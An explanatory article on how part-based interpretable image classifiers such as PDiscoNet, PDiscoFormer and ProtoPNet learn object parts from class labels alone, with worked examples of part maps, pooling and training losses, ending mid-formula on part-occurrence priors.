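# Image classifiers that explain themselves by object parts: how the parts are learned and whether they show the model's reasoning

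## Classifying by parts: what the reader needs to know first

A part-based image classifier divides a photograph into a few regions, such as the head, wings and tail of a bird, and computes its class from those regions. It returns the class and a map of the regions, and its designers offer the map as an explanation of the class. Most of these classifiers do fine-grained classification, which means they distinguish classes within one broader kind, such as species of bird or models of car.

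*Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (Huang and Li, 2020) opens with a model that takes a photograph of a bird and predicts "Yellow-headed Blackbird". The model also produces two images. One uses colours to mark the regions of the photograph that the model treats as parts, and the other shows how much each region contributed to the prediction. For bird photographs, the model uses five parts, and Huang and Li describe the regions it finds as head, body, wings with tail, and beak with legs. They trained it on photographs and species names, without labels showing where the parts were.

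A birdwatcher would find much of this reasonable. The adult male is mostly black with a yellow head and breast, so the regions should include the head. The beak-and-legs region is stranger, because people don't usually think of a beak and two legs as one part.

Maps like these raise three questions. How can a network learn to find a head when its training images are labeled only with the species? Why should the maps count as an explanation of the prediction rather than just a picture shown beside it? And do the regions match what people mean by parts?

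### Labels, patches and receptive fields

The species name is an image-level label, meaning it gives the class of the whole image but not the location of anything in it. *OPAL* (2026), a recent classifier of this kind, states that the setting excludes part labels, segmentation masks (pixel-by-pixel outlines) and any other information about regions. The network can't even use the word "headed" in "Yellow-headed Blackbird", because it receives the species as a number between 1 and 200.

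Papers use different names for learning parts this way. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) calls it "weakly supervised" and reserves "unsupervised" for methods that use no labels. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) uses both terms for its own model, which learns from class labels.

Each model starts with a backbone, a large network already trained on a bigger collection of images. The backbone turns the photograph into a grid and gives every cell a feature vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. A patch is one cell with its vector. The grid can be coarse. In one well-known convolutional model, a bird photograph 224 pixels on a side becomes a grid of 7 by 7 patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into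 small squares at the start. With squares 16 pixels on a side, the same photograph gives 14 by 14 patches.

A patch's vector can depend on much more of the image than the square beneath it. A feature's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring cells, so the field widens with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) shows how to calculate the field's size, and the table that comes with its software library, *receptive field*, lists 1,027 pixels for ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer network. Huang and Li build on that network and crop their bird photographs to 448 pixels a side. At that size, a patch in one corner of the full network's last grid can depend on pixels in the opposite corner.

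The pixels in a receptive field do not all have equal influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian curve, so the pixels with a real effect fill only a fraction of the field. A convolutional patch is therefore more local than you would expect from the figure of 1,027. Vision transformers have no such fall-off built in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the self-attention layers, which let patches exchange information, are global. The network has to learn from data which patches are near each other.

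If a model explains a prediction with a part map that highlights the head, the reader will assume that the head's features describe the head. This property is called locality. It fails when information from outside a region gets into that region's features, which is called leakage. Van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) concede at the end of *PDiscoNet* that a mask over deep features doesn't guarantee that only the region under the mask has shaped them.

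### Saliency maps and their limit

The more common way to inspect an image classifier is a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most influence the output. Methods such as Grad-CAM compute one from an already trained network, so *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) classes them as post-hoc, in contrast to models whose structure provides the explanation.

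Saliency maps are good at exposing classifiers that rely on spurious correlations. When the bright area lies on the background or on the wrong object, developers can see the problem and try to remove it. The maps help much less when the bright area is where it should be and the answer is still wrong. If a classifier mistakes a yellow-headed blackbird for another species and the map highlights the whole bird, the map doesn't explain the error. To address this, van der Klis and colleagues split the bright area into parts that keep their meaning from image to image, so that a "head" map lying on the feet would itself be a warning.

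*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) criticizes these saliency maps more harshly. It shows a photograph of a dog with two maps, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look nearly the same. Knowing which pixels a network used does not reveal how it used them, and papers that show the map only for the correct class hide this from their readers. One example cannot establish how common such pairs are, but Rudin gives a reason to expect many: saliency maps tend to follow edges, and the edges in a photograph are the same whichever class the map is for.

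Her wider objection concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. She argues that a perfectly faithful separate explanation would be identical to the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She recommends building models that are interpretable to begin with. Three main families of image classifier are designed to be interpretable through parts or attributes, and they have different training requirements.

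### Three families of models

Partition models include Huang and Li's region grouping, PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer. They need image-level labels and the number of foreground parts, K, which the researcher picks before training. The model learns a reference vector for each part, called a part prototype, and compares every image patch with all the prototypes. This produces a part map for each part, a grid of values between 0 and 1 for how strongly each patch belongs to that part. In PDiscoNet and its successors, another map covers the background, and all the maps together form the part partition, whose values sum to 1 at every patch. The model pools the patches under each map into a part vector and computes the class from these vectors. The user sees one image coloured by part and, in Huang and Li's model, a weight for each part. All classes share the same parts, typically about eight, so a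 given colour should mark the same kind of thing on a blackbird and on a gull, a property called semantic consistency.

The first part-prototype network was ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). It is trained from image-level labels, although for most of the bird experiments the photographs were first cropped using the dataset's bounding boxes. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for 200 species, and training ties each prototype to an actual patch from a training image of its class. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network gives the head a similarity score of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species, and the wing a score of 4.392 to a prototypical wing. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get a total for the class. The user sees pairs of image regions, one from the new photograph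 and one from the training set, with a score for each pair.

This design does not divide the image into parts. For one photograph of a Florida jay, for example, the three nearest prototypes were all wings. Later networks of this type share prototypes between classes, but Aniraj and colleagues note in the PDiscoFormer paper that some still keep more than 500, which is a lot to look through. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, lists the reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Anyone can check from the architecture that its last layer is a simple linear one that uses only the prototypes. The review also lists the idea that the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data, which has to be tested by experiment.

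Concept bottleneck models require the most work from whoever prepares the data. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict attributes that people have named and annotated, and then to compute the class from the predicted attributes alone. For birds they use 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The user can read the list of predicted attributes, correct a wrong one and see how the predicted class changes, but the list doesn't show which pixels led to "black wings". Because the bird annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of the species the result. A mostly brown female yellow-headed blackbird therefore gets the same attributes as a black male. Their most accurate bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network of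 the same design.

Newer versions avoid the annotation work. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, replaces the human annotators. The supervision is then only as reliable as CLIP's scores, which may not reflect what is in a given photograph.

The families overlap. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) assigns each patch to exactly one of 1,024 visual concepts, using at most 16 per image. The result resembles a part partition, but the method learns it without class labels and adds a classifier afterwards.

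According to Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, all three families share a weakness. The models take their evidence from deep features, after the backbone has mixed information across the image. If beak colour and leg colour usually go together in the training photographs, the features at the beak may come to encode leg colour. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) calls selecting evidence at this stage late masking. The alternative, early masking, applies the mask at the input, so the hidden patches never enter the computation.

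### The datasets

Four collections of images recur in the experiments. Huang and Li, van der Klis and colleagues, and Aniraj and colleagues describe them as follows.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Annotation available for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of birds | 200 species | 15 body points |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of faces | 10,177 people, or 40 attributes such as "smiling" | 5 facial points |
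| PartImageNet | about 16,500 in the version used for PDiscoNet | 158 in the whole dataset, in 11 groups | masks of about 40 kinds of part |
| Oxford Flowers | 8,189 photographs of flowers | 102 kinds | masks of the whole foreground |

The datasets differ in how much their images have parts in common. Nearly every face in CelebA shows two eyes, a nose and a mouth. All the birds in CUB have the same body plan, but a pose or a branch may hide the legs. PartImageNet includes snakes, aeroplanes, cars and four-legged animals, so a given part can occur in only some of the images. Some parts, such as a snake's body, are also neither small nor compact. Flowers adds another difficulty because one photograph may contain several blooms.

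Researchers use the part annotations only to test partition models, not to train them. To compare part maps with annotated points, they usually fit a linear regression that predicts the points from the centres of the maps. Fitting the regression requires annotated images (5,379 for CelebA), but this happens after the model has finished learning and cannot change its maps. On Oxford Flowers, which has no part annotations, Aniraj and colleagues merge all the parts that PDiscoFormer finds and compare the result with the foreground mask. A high score means that the parts together cover the flower, but it would be just as high if the boundary between two parts ran through the middle of a petal.

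## How a model divides an image into parts and computes a class from them

A partition model computes a class from patches, and for a tiny image the calculation is short enough to do by hand. PDiscoNet's version is the easiest to follow, and PDiscoFormer uses most of the same calculation.

### From patches to part maps

Number the patches of an H by W grid i = 1, 2 and so on up to HW, and write zᵢ for the feature vector of patch i, a list of D numbers. The K part prototypes, and one more for the background, are lists of the same length, and the model uses the same ones for every image. In the formula that van der Klis and colleagues give, the map of part k has this value at patch i:

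aₖᵢ = exp(−‖zᵢ − pₖ‖²) / Σₗ exp(−‖zᵢ − pₗ‖²)

Here pₖ is the prototype of part k, and ‖zᵢ − pₖ‖² is the squared distance between patch and prototype, which is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The numerator is 1 when the patch matches the prototype exactly and falls quickly towards 0 as the distance grows. The denominator adds up the same expression for all K + 1 prototypes, so the values at each patch sum to 1. This operation, exponentiating and then dividing by the total, is called a softmax.

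Suppose an image has only four patches, with feature vectors (2, 0), (1.5, 0.5), (0, 2) and (0, 0). There are two parts, with prototypes at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the background prototype is at (0, 0). The second patch is at squared distance 0.5 from part 1, 4.5 from part 2 and 2.5 from the background. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.011 and 0.082, which add up to 0.700, and dividing by that total gives 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117. The same steps for the other patches complete the part partition:

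| Patch | Part 1 | Part 2 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| (0, 2) | 0.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| (0, 0) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.965 |
| Total (the part's mass) | 1.87 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The squared distance expands to ‖zᵢ‖² − 2zᵢ·pₖ + ‖pₖ‖². The term ‖zᵢ‖² is the same for every prototype, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a linear classifier that sorts patches into parts, with flat boundaries between them. In the example, the boundary between part 1 and the background is the line where the first coordinate is 1.

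The formula also doesn't include a patch's position in the photograph. The model assigns each patch to a part based on its features, so it can assign both wings of a bird, and a patch of bark that looks similar, to the same part. If the maps show connected regions, this is due to either the backbone's features or the training losses.

### From part maps to a class

PDiscoNet next pools the patches under each map into a part vector vₖ, computes a list of class scores sₖ from each part vector, and averages the lists:

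vₖ = (1/HW) Σᵢ aₖᵢ zᵢ

sₖ = W vₖ

s = (1/K) Σₖ sₖ

The classifier W is a table of weights with one row for each of the C classes and one column for each of the D features. All parts share it. A final softmax turns the averaged scores s into class probabilities. The average covers only the K foreground parts, although the background also has a vector. Aniraj and colleagues state that PDiscoFormer leaves the background vector out of the scoring.

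In the example, the vector for part 1 comes mostly from the first two patches, which have weights 0.982 and 0.867. Dividing the weighted sum by 4 gives (0.82, 0.11). The vector for part 2 is (0.01, 0.49). Suppose there are two classes, A with weights (1, 0) and B with weights (0, 1). Part 1 then scores 0.82 for A and 0.11 for B, and part 2 scores 0.01 for A and 0.49 for B. The average score is 0.41 for A and 0.30 for B, so the model predicts A with a probability of about 53%.

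The model predicts A because part 1 is bigger. PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer both call vₖ a weighted average, but they divide by the number of patches in the whole grid rather than by the part's mass. Part 1 has a mass of 1.87 and part 2 has 1.02, so part 1 gets nearly twice the weight. Dividing each part by its own mass would give (1.75, 0.23) for part 1 and (0.02, 1.94) for part 2. The averages would then be 0.89 for A and 1.09 for B, and the prediction would change to B with the same patches, maps and classifier.

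The whole-grid rule also makes scores depend on how much of the picture the object fills. Adding four more background patches at (0, 0) to the example halves every score and lowers the probability of A from 53% to 51%. A bird photographed from farther away should therefore get a less confident prediction, other things being equal.

Work on slot attention, a related module that groups patches into whole objects by the same kind of softmax, offers an argument for keeping the area in. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler, 2024) compares the two pooling rules. It proves that no general formula can recover the fraction of patches a group holds after division by the group's own mass, but that such a formula exists for almost all settings of the model's weights after division by a constant. The choice of rule therefore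 determines whether the size of a part is available to later steps. Models that divided by the total number of patches also performed better on scenes with more objects than the training scenes. These experiments were on object segmentation, so they don't settle which rule is better for telling birds apart.

### Huang and Li's design

The older region-grouping model of Huang and Li makes the same kind of comparison but has no background prototype. Sky and branches have to go to one of the K parts. The exponent is also different:

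−‖(xᵢ − dₖ)/σₖ‖² / 2

Here xᵢ is the patch, dₖ is the prototype, and the new symbol σₖ is a width between 0 and 1 that the model learns separately for each part. PDiscoNet's formula is the special case where every width is about 0.707. A smaller width makes the similarity fall off faster with distance. If the width of part 1 in the example shrank to 0.3 while the others stayed at 0.707, the second patch would belong only 0.40 to part 1 and 0.53 to the part with its prototype at (0, 0), even though that prototype is farther away. Unequal widths also curve the boundaries between parts, because ‖xᵢ‖² no longer cancels. A part with a small width can occupy a small ball of feature space near its prototype, whereas PDiscoNet could only give it one side of a flat boundary.

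The pooling is where the designs really part ways. Huang and Li pool residuals, the differences between the patches and the prototype:

zₖ′ = Σᵢ qₖᵢ (xᵢ − dₖ)/σₖ / Σᵢ qₖᵢ

Here qₖᵢ is the assignment of patch i to part k. They then scale zₖ′ to length 1. If dₖ stands for a typical bird's head, the residual records how this head differs from a typical one, which is a sensible input for a species classifier. Dividing by the mass removes the effect of the part's area. Scaling to length 1 also removes the size of the difference, so a head that is slightly yellower than usual and one that is much yellower can end up with the same vector. In DisParQ, Pardyl and colleagues avoid this loss by scaling the pooled region and the prototype to length 1 before subtracting.

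Because Huang and Li's pooling uses residuals, applying it to the maps in the table lets patches that barely belong to part 2 determine its vector. The patch at (0, 2) coincides with the prototype of part 2, so its residual is zero. The vector therefore comes entirely from the other three patches, whose combined assignment to part 2 is below 0.04, and is then scaled up to length 1. Real patches don't match a prototype exactly, so the effect must be weaker in practice, but it should still be strongest for the regions that look most typical.

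Because of the same scaling, Huang and Li's model produces a full-length vector even for an absent part. If the legs are hidden, the model divides by the leg map's tiny mass and builds the vector from whatever faintly resembled legs, so it needs its attention weights to scale that vector down. In PDiscoNet, the leg map is close to zero everywhere when the legs are hidden, and so are the leg vector and its scores.

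One small sub-network, f, transforms the region vectors. Another computes an attention weight αₖ for each region, with a softmax so that the weights sum to 1. The class scores are then

W Σₖ αₖ f(zₖ)

Huang and Li's model combines the part vectors and then scores the result, whereas PDiscoNet scores each part and then combines the scores. Because W is linear, the order doesn't change the total, and you can also split Huang and Li's score into one share per part. The models differ in their weights, which change from image to image in Huang and Li's model but are fixed at 1/K for every part in PDiscoNet. In PDiscoNet, a part's area acts as a second, unlearned weight.

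Attention seems to do little for accuracy on faces. When Huang and Li removed it, their model recognised CelebA's facial attributes just as accurately (91.5%), and its errors in locating facial landmarks fell from 8.4% to 7.6% of the distance between the eyes. They kept attention because it gives each region a weight, which they read as the region's contribution. On birds, attention also makes up for the missing background prototype. Van der Klis and colleagues retested the model and found only two or three parts with an attention weight above 0.1, whether K was 4 or 16. Most of the others lay on background.

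### Why a shared classifier makes parts interchangeable

PDiscoNet applies the same W to the head vector as to the wing vector. Van der Klis and colleagues worried that this would push all parts toward similar features. They also pointed out that a misplaced part could help the model classify the image, since a map in the wrong place still yields a useful vector.

The algebra makes the problem look worse than that. Put the pooling formula into the average and collect the terms for each patch:

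s = (1/(K·HW)) W Σᵢ (a₁ᵢ + a₂ᵢ + … + a_Kᵢ) zᵢ

The bracket adds up all the foreground maps at patch i. Because the foreground and background maps together sum to 1 at each patch, the bracket equals 1 minus the background value. The class scores therefore depend on which patches count as foreground, not on how the model divides the foreground into parts. In the example, you could swap the maps of parts 1 and 2, or redraw the border between them, and the averages would still be 0.41 and 0.30. The coloured regions would then show which patches the classifier uses, but their division into parts would not explain its scores.

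The equality holds at test time, when every part is present. During training it is not quite exact, because PDiscoNet randomly drops whole part vectors, and the division of the image into parts determines what each drop removes.

A separate classifier for each part would solve this, but at a price. With 200 species and 16 parts, the shared classifier has 200 × D weights and separate ones would have 3,200 × D. Van der Klis and colleagues instead give each part a modulation vector mₖ, a learned list of D numbers, and multiply the part vector by it feature by feature before classification:

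sₖ = W (mₖ ⊙ vₖ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Sixteen modulation vectors add only 16 × D numbers. If part 1 has the vector (1, 0) and part 2 has (0, 1), part 1 passes on only the first feature and part 2 only the second. With the original maps, the averages are 0.41 for A and 0.25 for B. Swapping the two maps lowers them to 0.00 and 0.05. The result now depends on which patches go to which part, so the classification loss can penalise a head map that lands on the feet.

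Modulation gives each part its own classifier, though a restricted one. It can make yellow count heavily on the head and hardly at all on the legs. But if yellow weighs twice as much for one species as for another, that ratio is the same for every part, because mₖ multiplies the whole column of W. A modulation vector can also increase the contribution of a part that always covers few patches, such as the beak, partly offsetting its small size.

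Modulation has a modest measured benefit on birds. With 16 parts, removing it lowered PDiscoNet's accuracy on CUB from 87.49% to 86.36%. The parts' agreement with the annotated body parts, measured by normalised mutual information on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 56.87 to 53.45. On PartImageNet with 8 parts, agreement fell further, from 27.13 to 19.83, while accuracy rose slightly, from 88.58% to 89.42%. Modulation therefore helps the parts more reliably than the classification. Part dropout and the other training losses, which act directly on the maps and vectors, probably limit the decline in the parts when modulation is removed.

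In PDiscoFormer, Aniraj and colleagues replace modulation with layer normalisation. They subtract the mean of the part vectors' entries, divide by the standard deviation, and then apply weights and a bias specific to each part. The mean and deviation are computed over all parts of the image together, so a large part stays large relative to a small one. But an absent part no longer scores zero, because subtracting the mean and adding the bias gives it a nonzero vector.

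Without this step, PDiscoFormer's accuracy on CUB with 16 parts dropped from 88.72% to 69.73%. The whole drop should not be attributed to the parts becoming harder to distinguish, because PDiscoNet lost only about one point without modulation, and PDiscoFormer's agreement with the annotated bird parts fell only slightly, from 73.38 to 70.70. Layer normalisation also rescales the small vectors that come from dividing by the whole grid, and this may have mattered most for classification.

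In a later design for predicting attributes such as bill colour, Aniraj and colleagues (2026) returned to a single normalisation shared by all parts, to prevent "part-specific scaling artifacts". They instead changed the averaging so that, for each attribute, a softmax over the parts' scores sets each part's weight and the part with the highest score counts most. Applied to the example's scores without the normalisation, this rule gives 0.57 for A and 0.34 for B instead of 0.41 and 0.30.

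Under this rule, how the model divides the foreground affects the result, because evidence concentrated in one part counts for more than the same evidence spread over several. The numbering of the parts still has no effect, since swapping the two maps gives the same result, so only the prototypes and the losses can keep part 1 on heads and part 2 on wings.

### Soft and hard partitions

The partition in the table is soft because a patch can belong partly to several parts. To get a hard partition, where each patch belongs to exactly one part, methods usually take the argmax, the part with the largest value at each patch. *SCOPS* (2019), an earlier method that finds parts in a collection of images of one kind of object, does this. Its network produces K + 1 maps with a softmax across them, and the argmax gives the segmentation.

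A picture with one colour per patch shows a hard partition, but the model may have computed the class from a soft one. The difference is small in the example, where hard maps would give averages of 0.44 and 0.31, close to the soft result. It can be large on a realistic grid. Suppose an image has 28 by 28 patches, 700 of them background, and each background patch belongs to the head with a weight of only 0.01. Together they weigh as much as seven full patches, and a small head may cover only ten. A large share of the head vector would then come from the background, even though the coloured picture would show none of the background as head.

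Training can push the values towards 0 and 1. PDiscoFormer does this with a penalty on undecided patches and Gumbel-Softmax, a noisy version of the softmax. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* argues that the resulting values are still soft, and that only a discrete map can rule out leakage through small weights. This is right about the weights, but a discrete map applied to deep features still can't remove information from other patches that the backbone has already mixed into each patch.

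Hard partitions are difficult to train because a small change to a prototype usually leaves every argmax the same. The output then doesn't change, so the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the prototype, is zero. A common solution is the straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the hard maps but computes the gradient as if the maps were soft. For the second patch in the example, the model would compute its output with an assignment of 1 to part 1, but adjust its prototypes as if the assignment were 0.867.

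A method can also use a hard assignment in one step and a soft one in another. In DisParQ, the argmax selects the single concept that each location passes to the next stage, but according to Pardyl and colleagues' equations, the description of a region's appearance comes from pooling with the soft map.

### Partitions and overlapping maps

A partition, whether soft or hard, makes the parts compete for patches. A part-prototype network such as ProtoPNet instead computes each prototype's similarity map independently, so several maps can be high at the same patch. Sparse autoencoders, which describe each patch as a combination of a few learned features, also produce overlapping maps. Pardyl and colleagues compare methods on whether they assign one concept per patch. They report that ProtoPNet does not and that PDiscoFormer does so partially, which is a fair description of a soft partition.

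If ProtoPNet had two identical head prototypes, both of their maps would be high over the whole head, and the same patches would count twice if both prototypes had positive weights for the class. In PDiscoNet, each prototype would get about half of the head, and the total weight of the patches would be the same as with one. This makes a partition easier to read, because readers don't have to work out how much of the evidence under one colour is also under another.

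Making maps compete doesn't by itself produce parts that the classes share. *OPAL* applies a softmax across its maps at every location, but each map belongs to a particular class, so a map for one species' head competes with a map for another's. It then keeps only the highest value in each map. The paper argues that one location therefore can't support several prototypes at once, but the softmax only encourages this separation, since two maps can each have the value 0.5 at the same place.

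One advantage of overlapping maps is that they can all be low for the same patch. A softmax considers only how close each prototype is relative to the others, so it assigns a patch to the parts even if the patch resembles none of the prototypes. In the example, a patch at (5, 5) is far from all three prototypes, but the softmax assigns half of it to part 1, half to part 2 and almost none to the background, although the patch may show an object the model has never seen. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* adds a check on the actual distance. If a patch is farther from its part's prototype than nearly all the training patches assigned to that part, the model moves it to the background.

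## What makes a region a part when nobody has labelled parts

Many different divisions of a bird into parts lead to the right class scores, so class labels alone don't determine the parts. Without modulation, PDiscoNet's scores stay exactly the same when you redraw the border between two parts. With modulation, the scores can change, but different divisions can still work because the classifier learns weights that suit the parts it gets. One model could end the head at the neck and another halfway down the breast, and both could still name the species, so the classification loss does little to favour the neck.

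Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study the same problem with handwritten digits. A model sees two digits and learns to predict whether their sum is odd or even. It is supposed to identify the digits, but it can get every label right by recording only whether each digit is odd. The paper derives a formula for the number of such unintended solutions and shows that there can be exponentially many. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a simpler example in which the label is the sum itself. If the sum is 10, nine pairs of digits fit it, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. One labelled image of each digit removes the ambiguity. The equivalent for birds would be a few photographs with the head and wings marked, which partition models don't use. The counts don't apply to part maps, because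 they are for concepts with a few discrete values, but the cause of the ambiguity is the same.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Bortolotti and colleagues accept a model's concepts as the intended ones if they match after renumbering, and the same tolerance makes sense for parts. It matters whether the model has a part for heads, but not whether that part is number 1 or 3, as long as the number is the same in every image.

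In Huang and Li's face model, classification accuracy was a poor indicator of how well the model had learned parts. They trained the model with and without its one added assumption about parts, which concerns how often each part occurs. Without the assumption, the error in locating facial landmarks rose from 8.4% to 12.3%, while accuracy on facial attributes fell only from 91.5% to 91.3%.

Without part labels, the designers have to say what a part is. Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction* that there is no generally accepted formal definition of "part", and that the principles a designer picks determine what kind of parts the model finds. Several of these principles come from *SCOPS*, which learned parts without any class labels. It required each part to be concentrated in space, stable under changes of pose and consistent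 from one object to the next, and it required the parts together to make up the object. Each requirement was expressed as a loss, a number that training reduces. *SCOPS* adapted the losses for concentration and stability from work on finding landmarks, and PDiscoNet combines versions of the *SCOPS* losses with class labels. Each loss relies on an assumption about parts that can be false.

### Compact regions

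The concentration loss expresses the idea that a part occupies one small area. In the form that van der Klis and colleagues use, it is the spatial variance of the part maps, averaged over the parts:

L_conc = (1/K) Σₖ [σᵥ²(Aₖ) + σₕ²(Aₖ)]

Aₖ is the map of part k, and σᵥ² and σₕ² are the variances of its vertical and horizontal positions. A part that fills a square of 5 by 5 patches has a variance of 2 in each direction, so it contributes 4 to the sum. A snake that lies straight across the picture, covering the same area with a single row of 25 patches, contributes 52. The model can reduce the loss by dividing the snake into five parts, each five patches long, which contribute 2 each.

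Flowers cause a different problem because the loss favours treating a left bloom and a right bloom as different parts, although they are the same kind of thing. This works against semantic consistency. If one map covers two blooms of 5 by 5 patches whose centres are 20 columns apart, it contributes 104 to the loss. Giving each bloom its own part reduces this to 4 per part.

PDiscoNet does worst on flower photographs. In the comparison by Aniraj and colleagues, it classified 77.5% of Oxford Flowers images correctly with two parts, against 93.1% for Huang and Li's model, which has no concentration loss. The overlap between PDiscoNet's combined parts and the true foreground rose from 19% with two parts to 35% with four and 49% with eight, as you would expect if each part can cover only a small block. The two models differ in other ways, so the loss may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

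The loss affects the outline of even compact parts. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* notes that the loss penalises patches far from a part's centre much more than near ones, which makes the parts roughly square. But convolutional backbones do worse without it. When it was removed from SCOPS, some parts spread over large areas of the face, and the landmark error rose from 15.0% to 21.9%. PDiscoFormer replaces it with a total variation loss, which discourages ragged maps without requiring them to be small.

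### Parts that differ from one another

A model trained to detect several parts may detect the same one several times. In *PARTICUL*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2022) trained a set of part detectors on CUB without class labels. To keep the detectors on different parts, they added up the detectors' activations at each location and penalised totals above 1. Without this penalty, all the detectors converged on the bird's head.

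That penalty would do nothing in a partition, where the maps already sum to 1 at every patch. Two parts can still have nearly identical prototypes, though, and share every head patch half and half. PDiscoNet's orthogonality loss works on the part vectors instead of the locations:

L_orth = Σₖ Σ_{l≠k} (vₖ · vₗ) / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₗ‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two part vectors. It equals 1 if they point the same way, as they would for two parts that share the head equally, and 0 if they are at right angles. PDiscoNet applies this constraint to the part vectors of each photograph, while *SCOPS* applies a similar one to the reference vectors that all images share.

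Two parts can have nearly the same features, as a pair of eyes does, although the orthogonality loss assumes that different parts have different features. On CelebA, PDiscoNet gives the area around each eye its own part, which lowers the concentration loss because one map over both eyes would have a large variance. The orthogonality loss then pushes the features of the two eyes apart, even though the eyes look almost the same. Since training adjusts the whole backbone, the model could reduce this loss by encoding which side of the face a patch is on. Nobody seems to have measured whether PDiscoNet does this, but if it does, the vector for an eye encodes its side of the face as well as its appearance.

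On birds, *SCOPS* instead often puts the left and right wings into one part. Grouping them by kind is sensible, but it means that the centre of the "wing" part lies on the body when a bird spreads its wings.

### Parts that move with the image

If you turn a photograph by 30 degrees, the head should still be the head, only turned. The equivariance loss turns this into a test that needs no annotation. The model processes a photograph X and a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy T(X), undoes the transformation on the copy's part maps, and compares them with the original maps:

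L_equiv = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ cos(Aₖ(X), T⁻¹(Aₖ(T(X))))

The cosine here treats each map as one long list of numbers. The loss is zero when the two sets of maps agree up to scale.

Few people would dispute the claim for rotations and shifts of a whole picture, but it compares each photograph only with itself. A model could put part 1 on the head of every blackbird and the tail of every gull and still satisfy it. Rotating a photograph also doesn't show how a bird looks when it folds a wing or turns to face the camera. *SCOPS* reports no improvement from transformations that bend the image. It concludes that artificial changes can't stand in for the differences between real objects, and adds a loss that ties each part to a shared vector in the features of a pretrained network. In PDiscoNet, consistency between birds depends on the shared prototypes and on which regions the backbone gives similar features.

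How much an assumption helps depends on the objects. Choudhury and colleagues combine equivariance with the assumption that a part has roughly one colour, which they admit is wrong for a car's wheels or a striped garment. They removed one loss at a time and measured agreement with the annotation inside the foreground. On birds, agreement fell by 16.7 points without equivariance and 7.5 without the colour loss. On photographs of clothes, it fell by 3.3 points without equivariance and 13.5 without the colour loss. Colour is more likely to differ between trousers and a shirt than between a bird's wing and back.

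### How often a part has to appear

*SCOPS* assumes that every part appears in every image. That rules out a bird with hidden legs, and it makes no sense for a collection that mixes snakes with aeroplanes. PDiscoNet's presence loss asks for much less:

L_pres = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ max avgpool(aₖᵢ)

The maximum is over all patches of all images in a batch, the small set of images the model processes in one training step, so a part avoids the penalty if it appears clearly in at least one image. The average pooling over small neighbourhoods stops a part from avoiding the penalty just because a single patch has a high value.

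Even this weak requirement fails when a part is rare. Suppose a dataset has 11 equally common groups, one of which is snakes, and one part represents a snake's body. About 22% of 16-image batches will contain no snake, and in those the loss pushes the snake part onto some other object.

PDiscoFormer adds a stricter rule for the background, which must appear in every image, preferably near the edges. Aniraj and colleagues found that without this rule, the model treated the background as one of its foreground parts, and accuracy on CUB fell from 88.7% to 83.6%. A close-up in which the object fills the frame would break the rule, but such photographs are uncommon in these datasets.

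Allowing parts to be absent creates a new problem, because one part can then cover the whole object in every image. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* describes this collapse in its own model, MPAE, which learns without class labels. MPAE requires each part to appear once in a small group of images and each image to contain at least one part. A single part covering the whole object would still meet the second requirement, so MPAE needs a further loss that pulls each part's vector toward the features of its own region and away from those of the other parts' regions.

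Huang and Li specify how often each part should occur. For each image, they slightly smooth the part's map and take its highest value as a measure of whether the part is present. They want these values, which lie between 0 and 1, to follow a U-shaped Beta distribution over a batch of images, so that the part is usually either clearly present or clearly absent.

To compare the values with the prior, they use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance you would have to move the values to turn one distribution into the other. In one dimension it only requires sorting:

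L_W = (1/N) Σₙ |log(τₙ + ε) − log(F⁻¹((2n − 1)/2N) + ε)|

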